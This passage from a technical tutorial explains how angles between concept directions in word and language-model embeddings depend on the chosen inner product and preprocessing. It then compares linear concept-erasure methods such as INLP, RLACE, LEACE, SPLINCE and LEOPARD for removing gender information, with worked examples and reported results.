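If every axis holds an equal share of the squared length, the variance of the cosine is again 1/d. If 8 of the 300 axes hold half of the squared length, divided evenly among them, and the other 292 divide the rest evenly, the standard deviation rises to 0.18. Cosines then vary as much as they would in a space with 31 dimensions.

### A shared mean and a few dominant axes

Real embeddings are uneven in this way. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several and found that all the words in each share a large common vector, the mean μ. After they subtracted it, a few axes still accounted for much of the remaining squared length. The last column of the table below gives |μ|²/|v|², the cosine that two words of average length would have if they shared only the mean.

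| Embedding | Average length of a word vector | Length of the mean | Cosine from the mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.14 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Centring, which subtracts μ from every word vector, removes this effect. It changes the cosines between single words and between directions that each come from one word list. A concept direction computed as the difference between two class means stays the same, because μ cancels.

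The dominant axes do not cancel. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two are closely related to word frequency. If the positive words in one list are more common than the negative ones, and the informal words in another are more common than the formal ones, both concept directions will point partly along a frequency axis. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with that axis and they share nothing else, their cosine with each other is 0.25. Deleting that axis reduces their cosine to 0.

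Mu and Viswanath propose centring the vectors and then deleting roughly the top d/100 principal components. They deleted three for word2vec and two for GloVe. This improved the correlation with human similarity ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. For GloVe on the SimLex-999 word pairs, the correlation rose from 0.408 to 0.450. The exception was GloVe on an older list, RG65, where the correlation fell from 0.770 to 0.744.

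Deleting a dominant axis can also delete part of the concepts under study. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines how language models represent two timers at once, each in its own plane. Removing the direction that the planes shared most closely raised the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees. But a probe reading one of the timers from the removed direction alone achieved about 47% of the above-chance accuracy of a probe reading it from the timer's full plane.

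### Choosing an inner product

Stretching the space changes the angle between two concepts but loses no information, because an inverse stretch recovers the original vectors. A linear probe can classify the stretched words exactly as before if its weights change to match, so the stretch doesn't affect whether such a probe can detect a concept.

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The ordinary one is x·y. Any other has the form

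⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. Using M = AᵀA has the same effect as multiplying all vectors by A and then taking ordinary dot products. Take the overlapping directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) again. With

M = [1 −0.75; −0.75 2.125],

Mv is (0, 1.25), so ⟨u, v⟩ = 0 and the two directions are perpendicular. A suitable M exists for any two directions that do not lie on the same line.

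Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether it contains or intersects another, but such a map can change cosines and right angles. A claim about angles therefore depends on the inner product as well as the vectors. Yao and colleagues add that if the claim is meant to cover more than one trained model, researchers must also show that the angle stays the same across training runs.

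Whitening uses the data to choose the inner product. If the word vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, whitening replaces each x by Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), which amounts to setting the inner product's matrix M to Σ⁻¹. In whitened coordinates, the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between the words' scores along them, so a right angle means the scores are uncorrelated.

The matrix M above is an example. Suppose every word vector is au + bv, where the amounts a and b are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and each have variance 1. Then Σ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ = [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64], and its inverse is M. Whitening makes u and v perpendicular here only because a and b are uncorrelated.

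Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, recommends whitening word embeddings or removing their top components as simple fixes when dominant directions distort similarity. Both can improve measurements, but they also change what a right angle between two concepts means.

### The causal inner product

A language model computes the probability of the next word with a formula much like the one in word2vec. It turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). As in word2vec, stretching the output vectors changes no probability if the context vectors change to compensate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that training does not determine an inner product, so researchers need another principle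 for choosing one.

Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. Language and gender are causally separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is an inner product that equals zero for every pair of causally separable concepts.

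This definition makes right angles a requirement. To find an inner product that meets it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Place the directions of d separable concepts in the columns of a matrix G. The assumption then implies that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is diagonal, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The d numbers on the diagonal remain free. Setting them all to 1 gives

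⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀCov(γ)⁻¹y,

which is whitening applied to the output vectors.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested this on LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023 with 4,096-dimensional vectors. They computed directions for 27 concepts, mostly grammatical, such as singular and plural, by averaging the vector differences within word pairs. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two have similar rules for capital letters.

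The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. The causal inner product improved on it mainly for word frequency, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary product and much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the causal product still reflected the concepts' meanings, but the ordinary product did not.

They also changed the model's output by adding a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹g to the context vector λ(x), where g is the male-to-female direction. For the text "Long live the", this made *queen* more likely than *king*. In general, the odds of *queen* against *king* rose, while those of *King* against *king* hardly moved. This agrees with the angles but isn't separate evidence for them, because adding a vector s to λ(x) changes the log odds of two words y and y′ by exactly s·(γ(y) − γ(y′)). If s is Cov(γ)⁻¹g, that change is the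 causal inner product of g with the difference between the two words' vectors.

In this calculation, a right angle between two concepts means that pushing the context vector towards one leaves the odds for the other unchanged. The calculation covers only the model's last step, so it does not show whether earlier layers process the two concepts separately. Researchers still use the method, for example to compare languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

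### Right angles between random word groups

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to categories within categories. It gives each concept a vector with a length as well as a direction. If p is the vector for *animal* and c the vector for *mammal*, the theory predicts that p is perpendicular to c − p. What makes a mammal different from other animals would then be separate from what makes it an animal. The theory also predicts that a set of categories such as mammals, birds and fish forms a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. The paper reports both patterns in Gemma, using 957 concepts from the WordNet dictionary.

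*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version of an objection first posted on the forum LessWrong. The same code found the same right angles and simplices in groups of random words, one of which began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly* and *cactus*. It also found them in animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained output vectors. Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although the two emotions are opposites. The emotion result seems a weaker objection, since words for opposite feelings often occur in similar contexts and need not have opposite vectors.

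A limiting case explains the result for random groups. If the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular and equally long. If their length is 1, p is the mean of any n of them, and c is the mean of any smaller group taken from those n, then p·c = 1/n and p·p = 1/n, so p·(c − p) = 0. The prediction therefore holds exactly in this case for any nested word lists, including meaningless ones.

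Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the word vectors perpendicular to each other. Golechha and colleagues argue that it still makes them nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines around 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022. Finding that concepts form a simplex is even less informative. Four points, for example, form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which practically never happens by chance in so many dimensions.

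In controls added to a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues paired a child concept c with a random parent p and found that the cosine between p and c − p was clearly different from zero. This is expected, because if p and c have equal length and a cosine of ρ, the cosine between p and c − p is −√((1 − ρ)/2), or −0.71 when p and c are perpendicular. The large number of dimensions alone therefore cannot explain the pattern.

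A right angle between a parent concept and its child can arise just because their word lists share words. When researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angle remained as long as the parent's list included the child's words. After they split the data so that this was no longer true, the right angle disappeared for the shuffled vectors but persisted for the real ones.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found the same pattern in Gemma. The cosines were close to zero for true parents and well away from zero for shuffled parents. They then constructed vectors by assuming only that the co-occurrence of two words falls off exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. These vectors showed nearly the same right angles. The statistics from which word2vec learns are therefore enough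 to produce the pattern, without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The predicted relationship also does not hold in every language model. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) repeats the test on two newer models, using whitened vectors for texts about 32 mathematical structures, and finds no such relationship in either. The cosine between p and c − p was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. In these models, the vectors of a concept and its parent were almost as close to perpendicular as those of unrelated concepts.

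Gemma's vectors for WordNet categories still show a real regularity, but it has an ordinary statistical explanation. Random groups also produce right angles and simplices, so the ones in the original plots are not evidence for this regularity.

### Right angles and new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that some models need right angles between concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they ask what properties the image vectors of a model such as CLIP must have for simple classifiers to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations.

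Suppose that images vary in shape and colour. A blue circle is at (0, 0), changing the circle to a square adds u = (1, 0), and changing blue to red adds v = (0.6, 0.8). A linear classifier is trained to tell circles from squares on every combination except the red circle. The line that separates the blue circle from the squares at (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8) with the widest margin is x₁ = 0.5. The red circle, at (0.6, 0.8), is on the same side of this line as the squares, so the classifier labels it a square.

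If the blue circle is missing instead, the boundary runs parallel to v and classifies all four images correctly, so the result depends on which combination is missing. With v = (0, 1), the boundary is x₁ = 0.5 and classifies all four images correctly whichever combination is missing.

Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for k concepts with two values each. They assume that gradient descent trains linear classifiers on fixed image vectors, using a standard loss that leads to the widest gap between classes. They also assume that the classifiers are correct on all combinations whichever permitted training set is used, and that each image gets the same probabilities from every such set. The permitted sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those with one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept.

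Under these conditions, each image vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the changes for different concepts must be perpendicular. The converse also holds in this setting. The proof uses the ordinary inner product because gradient descent finds the classifier with the widest gap in ordinary distance. Stretching the vectors before training would generally lead to a different classifier.

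Requiring identical probabilities is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation. The proof also holds the image vectors fixed and varies the training set, whereas in practice developers train the image model once on one dataset. A model could therefore generalise fairly well without exact right angles.

In trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one part per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance, after whitening and after discarding dimensions that the classifiers did not use. The random baseline explained 12% to 42%. Models that fit this sum more closely also classified unseen combinations of concepts more accurately. The average cosine between changes in different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

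The untrained model's vectors are far from the 1/√d baseline, and training seems to move these models towards right angles, though not all the way. The link with accuracy is a correlation, and it concerns how well the sum fits, not the angles.

### Reporting an angle

To interpret an angle between two concepts, readers need to know the inner product, the preprocessing and a random baseline. The preprocessing includes centring, deleted components and whitening, along with the data used to compute them. The baseline should come from random word lists that have the same lengths and overlaps as the real ones and go through the same steps. For a neural network, an untrained copy is a useful second baseline.

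A complete report, with invented figures, might read: "The cosine between sentiment and formality was 0.04 under the ordinary dot product, after centring and removing three principal components. For 1,000 pairs of random word lists of the same sizes, 95% of cosines were between −0.15 and 0.15." Since 0.04 falls within that range, sentiment and formality are no closer to a right angle than chance would produce.

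## Removing a concept by projection

Once a concept has a direction q of length 1, we can delete it from a word vector w by computing

w′ = w − (w·q)q.

In rotated coordinates, this sets the first coordinate to zero, so every word has the same score on q. The formula guarantees only this. If words also differ by concept in other directions, a probe can still recover the concept.

### Hard debiasing

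In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used this formula in hard debiasing, a procedure for removing gender stereotypes. It starts from a gender subspace B, usually the main axis along which ten word pairs differ. It treats words that should keep their gender, such as *grandmother*, differently from other words.

The neutralise step applies to words that should have no gender, such as *babysit*. It deletes the part in B and rescales the rest to length 1:

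w → (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|.

The equalise step applies to sets of words that should differ only in gender, such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. Let μ be the mean of the set and ν = μ − μ_B the part of that mean outside B. Each word in the set becomes

w → ν + √(1 − |ν|²) (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|.

All words in the set now have the same part ν outside B, and the two words in a pair lie at equal distances on either side of zero inside B. If μ_B were not subtracted, *male* and *female* would end up with the same vector, because both lie on the female side of the axis in the Google News embedding.

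For example, suppose the first coordinate is gender, *grandmother* is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), *grandfather* is at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and *babysit* is at (0.28, 0.96, 0). *Babysit* has a dot product of 0.94 with *grandmother* and 0.58 with *grandfather*. Neutralising moves *babysit* to (0, 1, 0). The mean of the pair is (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), so ν is (0, 0.7, 0.4), and equalising moves the pair to (0.59, 0.7, 0.4) and (−0.59, 0.7, 0.4). *Babysit* now has a dot product of 0.7 with both words.

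Every neutralised word is equally similar to all the words in an equalised set, because those words differ only inside B and a neutralised word has no component in B. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only the listed sets and does not extend to probes.

Projection also requires deciding which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions, trained a linear SVM to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries, and treated the rest as neutral. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, so the projection probably removes gender from some gendered words by mistake.

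Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated *she*–*he* analogies to be stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after it. The answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on two word similarity tests and one analogy test changed by at most 0.4 points. But equalising also removes real differences between words. For example, *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, is also a verb for exempting someone from a new rule.

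Projection looks less effective when tested with probes. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed between one and ten principal components of the gender pairs from GloVe vectors. A linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words about as well as before. The main axis of ten pairs describes how those pairs differ, but thousands of stereotyped words may differ in another direction.

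### Deleting DensRay's gender coordinate

DensRay's rotation puts gender in the first coordinate, so deleting gender means dropping that coordinate from every word's vector, including those of *man* and *woman*. Dufter and Schütze compared the cosines of occupation words with *man* and *woman* before and after the deletion. Four of the five occupations closest to *man* before the deletion were still among the five closest afterward.

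| Occupation | *man*, before | *woman*, before | *man*, after | *woman*, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maestro | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| marksman | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| skipper | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| hitman | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The gaps fell by roughly half, to 0.08. The largest gap in favour of *woman* fell from 0.23, for *actress*, to 0.11, for *lawyer*.

If *man* and *woman* differed only in the deleted coordinate, they would now have the same vector and every gap would be zero. The remaining gaps therefore come from other differences between the two words. Some of those differences may have little to do with stereotypes, since *lawyer*, *ambassador* and *attorney* are now the occupations that lean most towards *woman*. Dufter and Schütze present this experiment as a qualitative demonstration and do not train a probe on the remaining coordinates.

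### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, uses probes to choose what to delete:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Delete the direction of its weights from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

Deleting one direction is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the deletions combine into a single orthogonal projection.

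When the procedure stops, we know only that the last classifier failed on its test data. Reaching that point can also take many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) applied INLP to 18 parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

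### Why a classifier's direction can be the wrong one

Let S and N be independent random numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and N is noise. We observe the vector

x = (S + N, N).

A linear classifier can recover S exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so its direction is (1, −1). The classifier uses the second coordinate only to cancel the noise in the first. Deleting this direction leaves the part of x along (1, 1), which is proportional to x₁ + x₂ = S + 2N. This sum has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 with S, so their correlation is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and a new classifier can still predict the label better than chance. INLP then deletes (1, 1) as well, which removes all the remaining information, including N.

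S averages about 0.80 when the label is positive and −0.80 when it is negative, while N averages 0 in both classes. The difference between the class means therefore points along (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves (0, N), which contains no information about the label.

The direction to delete is the mean difference, which is the direction the average vector moves when the label changes. The classifier's direction is best for predicting the label from a vector.

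### The number of deletions is not a dimension

Researchers have sometimes taken the number of rounds that INLP needs as the number of dimensions a concept occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this number can change when the information does not. Their proof generalises the example to

x = (S + aN, N),

where a is any fixed number. If a is 0, the classifier's direction and the mean difference are both (1, 0), and INLP stops after one deletion. For any other a, the classifier's direction is (1, −a). Deleting it leaves aS + (1 + a²)N, which still correlates with S, so INLP needs a second deletion.

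Changing a shears the points, sliding each one sideways in proportion to its second coordinate. We can undo this by subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first. For every a, we can read S from one direction and remove it by deleting one direction, (1, 0), but the number of directions INLP removes changes with a.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier that minimises squared error, with or without a penalty on large weights. A small shear may go unnoticed in practice. Without a penalty, the coordinate that remains after the first deletion explains a fraction

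(2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²)

of the variance of the label, or 13% for a = 1 but only 0.6% for a = 0.1.

Jin and colleagues also ran a version with limited data, in which the concept was an angle described by its sine and cosine. With 4,000 examples and no shear, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With shears of 0.5 or more, it accepted at least two rounds in all 20.

They found a similar effect in V-JEPA2, a video model, using a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. They measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Before any deletion, AUROC was 0.822, whether or not they first applied invertible maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. After ten deletions, it was 0.665 for the original vectors and 0.776 for the stretched ones.

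The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe do not rule out such maps, so the number of deletions can partly depend on an arbitrary feature of the trained embedding.

The count changes because INLP projects perpendicularly, and a shear does not preserve right angles. Transporting the metric, which means changing the inner product along with the vectors, fixes this. If the original analysis uses ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy and every x becomes Ax, the new analysis must use the matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀMA⁻¹. All angles then stay the same. Jin and colleagues prove that if any penalty on the classifier's weights changes in the same way, every round deletes the same information as before, so the count also stays the same.

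The inner product given by whitening changes in this way automatically. With a = 1, INLP under that inner product subtracts S(1, 0) from x, leaves (N, N) and stops after one round, as it does with a = 0. But transporting the metric does not establish which inner product was right in the first place, and a different choice may change the number of rounds.

### Mean projection

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues propose projecting out the direction of the difference between the two class means. This takes one projection and removes only one dimension, and they found it more effective than INLP in practice. When the word lists are balanced, DensRay's direction is nearly the same as the mean difference, so deleting its coordinate has nearly the same effect.

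Belrose and colleagues later proved that after this projection, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under any convex loss, such as squared error or the logistic loss. The projection gives both classes the same mean μ, so a linear predictor b + w·x has the same average score, b + w·μ, on each class. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. A predictor that always outputs b + w·μ therefore does at least as well.

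Belrose and colleagues call this property linear guardedness. They also prove the converse, that linear guardedness requires equal class means. For a concept with two or more classes, the class means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with every class label.

The guarantee has limits even against linear probes. Suppose four words of one class score 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some direction, and four words of the other class all score 0. Both means are 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight words correctly. A probe trained with a convex loss would not use this direction, because the large error on the word at −3 outweighs the gains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which is 0.75 in this example. The paper also distinguishes equal means overall from equal means within each category of another task. For example, the two genders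 could have equal means overall even if gender shifts the vectors one way among medical words and the opposite way among sports words.

Sampling error is a more practical problem, because the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the means. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, Jin and colleagues computed the mean difference from one sample, removed it, and trained and tested a classifier on fresh data. The classifier's AUROC was 0.88 when the first sample had 100 examples and 0.57 when it had 8,000. A mean difference computed from a few dozen words may therefore leave much of the concept in the rest of the vocabulary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also note that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class.

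### RLACE

Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (RLACE), from Ravfogel and colleagues, treats deletion as a game. One player chooses an orthogonal projection P that deletes K dimensions. The other player then trains the best linear classifier θ on the projected vectors. The solution is the projection that makes this best classifier as bad as possible:

max_P min_θ Σₙ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

For squared error and K = 1, the exact solution is to delete the direction Σₙ yₙxₙ. With two classes and centred vectors, this direction is the difference between the class means. INLP instead deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, so its first deletion is generally not the best one.

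The logistic loss has no such formula, and searching over all projections is hard. RLACE therefore searches a larger set of matrices, whose eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It alternates between improving the classifier and improving P. This search is not guaranteed to converge, but it worked well in the experiments.

On GloVe vectors, a linear classifier predicted gender almost perfectly before deletion. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance after RLACE deleted one dimension, but was still above chance after INLP deleted 20. Non-linear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after RLACE. Scores on three WEAT tests of gender stereotypes fell from 1.57–1.69 to 0.77–0.80. The correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 fell only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.392.

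Ravfogel and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Dimensions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| INLP | 50 | 52.0% | 71.3% |
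| RLACE | 1 | 52.2% | 79.2% |

INLP eventually hid gender just as well, but it cost almost nine percentage points of accuracy on professions. RLACE cost less than one.

### LEACE

Mean projection and RLACE both delete along the perpendicular. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) drops this requirement and looks for the smallest change that achieves linear guardedness. Let δ be the difference between two class means. Belrose and colleagues show that a map x → Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0. This settles which direction P must delete, but not where the vectors land. Minimising the average squared distance between old and new vectors gives, for two classes,

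r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the mean of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The same result comes from whitening the vectors, deleting the mean difference along the perpendicular, and undoing the whitening. In the original coordinates, it is an oblique projection.

The formula uses both directions from the example with S and N. Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the least-squares classifier, which measures how far the concept has shifted a vector. LEACE then moves the vector back by that amount along δ. In the example, δ points along (1, 0), Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −1), and the result is

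(S + N, N) − S(1, 0) = (N, N).

The average squared change is 1. Mean projection gives (0, N) with an average squared change of 2, because it also deletes the noise in the first coordinate.

LEACE minimises the average squared change under every inner product at once. It deletes at most k − 1 dimensions for a concept with k classes, so it deleted 17 in the test on 18 parts of speech. An error in Σ makes the change larger than necessary but does not affect the guarantee, because Pδ = 0 holds for any invertible Σ. Someone with a short list of labelled words can therefore compute Σ from the whole vocabulary.

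*MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a single direction by orthogonal projection is equivalent to LEACE if the vectors have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. The two methods differ in ordinary embeddings because the coordinates are correlated.

On BERT's vectors for biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance and was about 100 times faster than RLACE. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the average gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158 even though gender was hidden from linear probes.

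Methods with the same guarantee can do very different amounts of damage. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends mean projection to several classes. Belrose and colleagues used SAL and LEACE to delete part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. The error stayed at 0.69 when they deleted random subspaces of the same size. Part of the damage comes from losing part-of-speech information, which the model needs, but the difference between LEACE and SAL suggests that SAL also deletes much unrelated information.

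### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the overall change small but does not know which information matters for a later task. If the concept and the task overlap, deleting one weakens the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), requires

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

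where Σ_xz contains the covariances between the vectors and the unwanted concept, and Σ_xy those between the vectors and the task label. Among all projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the vectors least.

For example, if the mean difference is u = (1, 0) for the concept and v = (0.6, 0.8) for the task, SPLINCE is the oblique projection that maps u to zero and leaves v unchanged. It maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.75x₂, x₂). No such projection exists if u and v are parallel, and if they are nearly parallel, the projection requires large changes to the embeddings.

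Holstege and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of three Llama models. They scored professions for stereotype (high for *plumber*) and for factual gender (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). They then estimated how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with *he* instead of *she*. A factor of 1 means no effect. The stereotype factor was between 3.6 and 4.0 before projection, and SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all reduced it to between 0.79 and 0.88. The table gives the factor for factual gender.

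| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but it made the two Llama 2 models rely on factual gender more than they originally did, so preserving a covariance does not exactly preserve a model's behaviour.

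SPLINCE loses its advantage in the common case where someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE then all lead to the same predictions, because they delete the same directions and the new classifier can compensate for differences in where they project the vectors. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the later model stays fixed or its training penalises large weights. It sometimes failed when they applied it to the middle layers of a language model.

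### LEOPARD

All the methods so far aim to remove linear information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide a concept from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, because the vectors could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to make the whole distribution of vectors the same in every class, not only the mean. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions, where the user chooses r. To compare two classes, it measures the similarity of two projected vectors x and y by

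k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the distance at which similarity fades, and then computes

MMD² = (average k within class 1) + (average k within class 2) − 2 (average k between the classes).

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the projection to minimize this discrepancy, using several values of σ. With limited data, small differences in the means can remain, so a cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

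Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on GloVe vectors for 21,996 words and compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two methods that edit the vectors with a neural network. The probes were also neural networks, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. "Neighbours kept" is the average overlap between the half of the vocabulary closest to a word before the edit and the half closest to it afterwards, which would be 0.50 by chance. The last column gives the correlation with human similarity ratings.

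| Method | Gender accuracy | Neighbours kept | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, 75 dimensions kept | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The cascaded version hid gender best and did the least damage. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because the gender labels came from each word's position along the main axis of gender pairs, which explains the perfect accuracy on the original vectors. An overlap of 0.76 means that many neighbours changed, although Saillenfest and Lemberger say that an orthogonal projection preserves local structure.

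Accuracy on the main task fell more on biographies. Keeping 150 dimensions of BERT's vectors reduced accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, but it also reduced accuracy on professions from 80.0% to 65.5%. On tweets, the aim was to hide whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. FaRM and KRaM hid dialect better than cascaded LEOPARD with 15 dimensions, with 53.7% accuracy on dialect compared with 57.2%, and kept accuracy on sentiment higher, at 73.9% compared with 70.2%.

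### Choosing a method

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classifies LEACE and SPLINCE as covariance-based methods and INLP and RLACE as predictive ones. For linear probes, the covariance-based methods are the better default because they meet an exact condition and do not depend on how well a classifier was trained. LEACE suits most cases, and SPLINCE is suitable when the later model is fixed and its task is known. Hard debiasing is useful when only some words should change. LEOPARD is worth using only if non-linear probes are a real concern. Rotation-based alternatives for overlapping concepts, such as OSCaR, keep every dimension but do not hide the concept.

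In the table, k is the number of classes, and "linear guardedness" refers to the data that supplied the means.

| Method | Guarantee | Distortion | Dimensions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Neutral words are equally similar to all words in a listed set | Small on standard tests | Usually 1, for neutral words only |
| DensRay deletion | Every word scores zero on one coordinate | Not measured | 1 |
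| INLP | The last classifier failed on its test data | Grows with each round | 1 per round for two classes; 360 for 18 parts of speech |
| Mean projection | Linear guardedness | Larger than LEACE in general | 1 |
| RLACE | None, but linear probes fell to about chance in tests | Small in tests | Chosen by the user; 1 was enough for gender |
| LEACE | Linear guardedness | Smallest possible for a linear edit with this guarantee | At most k − 1 |
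| SPLINCE | Linear guardedness and unchanged covariance with the task | At least as large as LEACE | At most k − 1 |
| LEOPARD | None, but neural probes fell close to chance on GloVe | Large | Chosen by the user; all but 125 in the best GloVe test |

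## Checking what remains in the other dimensions

After a projection removes a concept direction, the concept may still be readable from the complement, the hundreds of dimensions the projection left unchanged.

### The 2019 tests for hidden gender bias

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two embeddings that were supposed to be free of gender bias. One was the Google News word2vec embedding after hard debiasing. The other was GN-GloVe, a 2018 variant of GloVe that pushes gender information into the last coordinate during training so users can drop that coordinate later.

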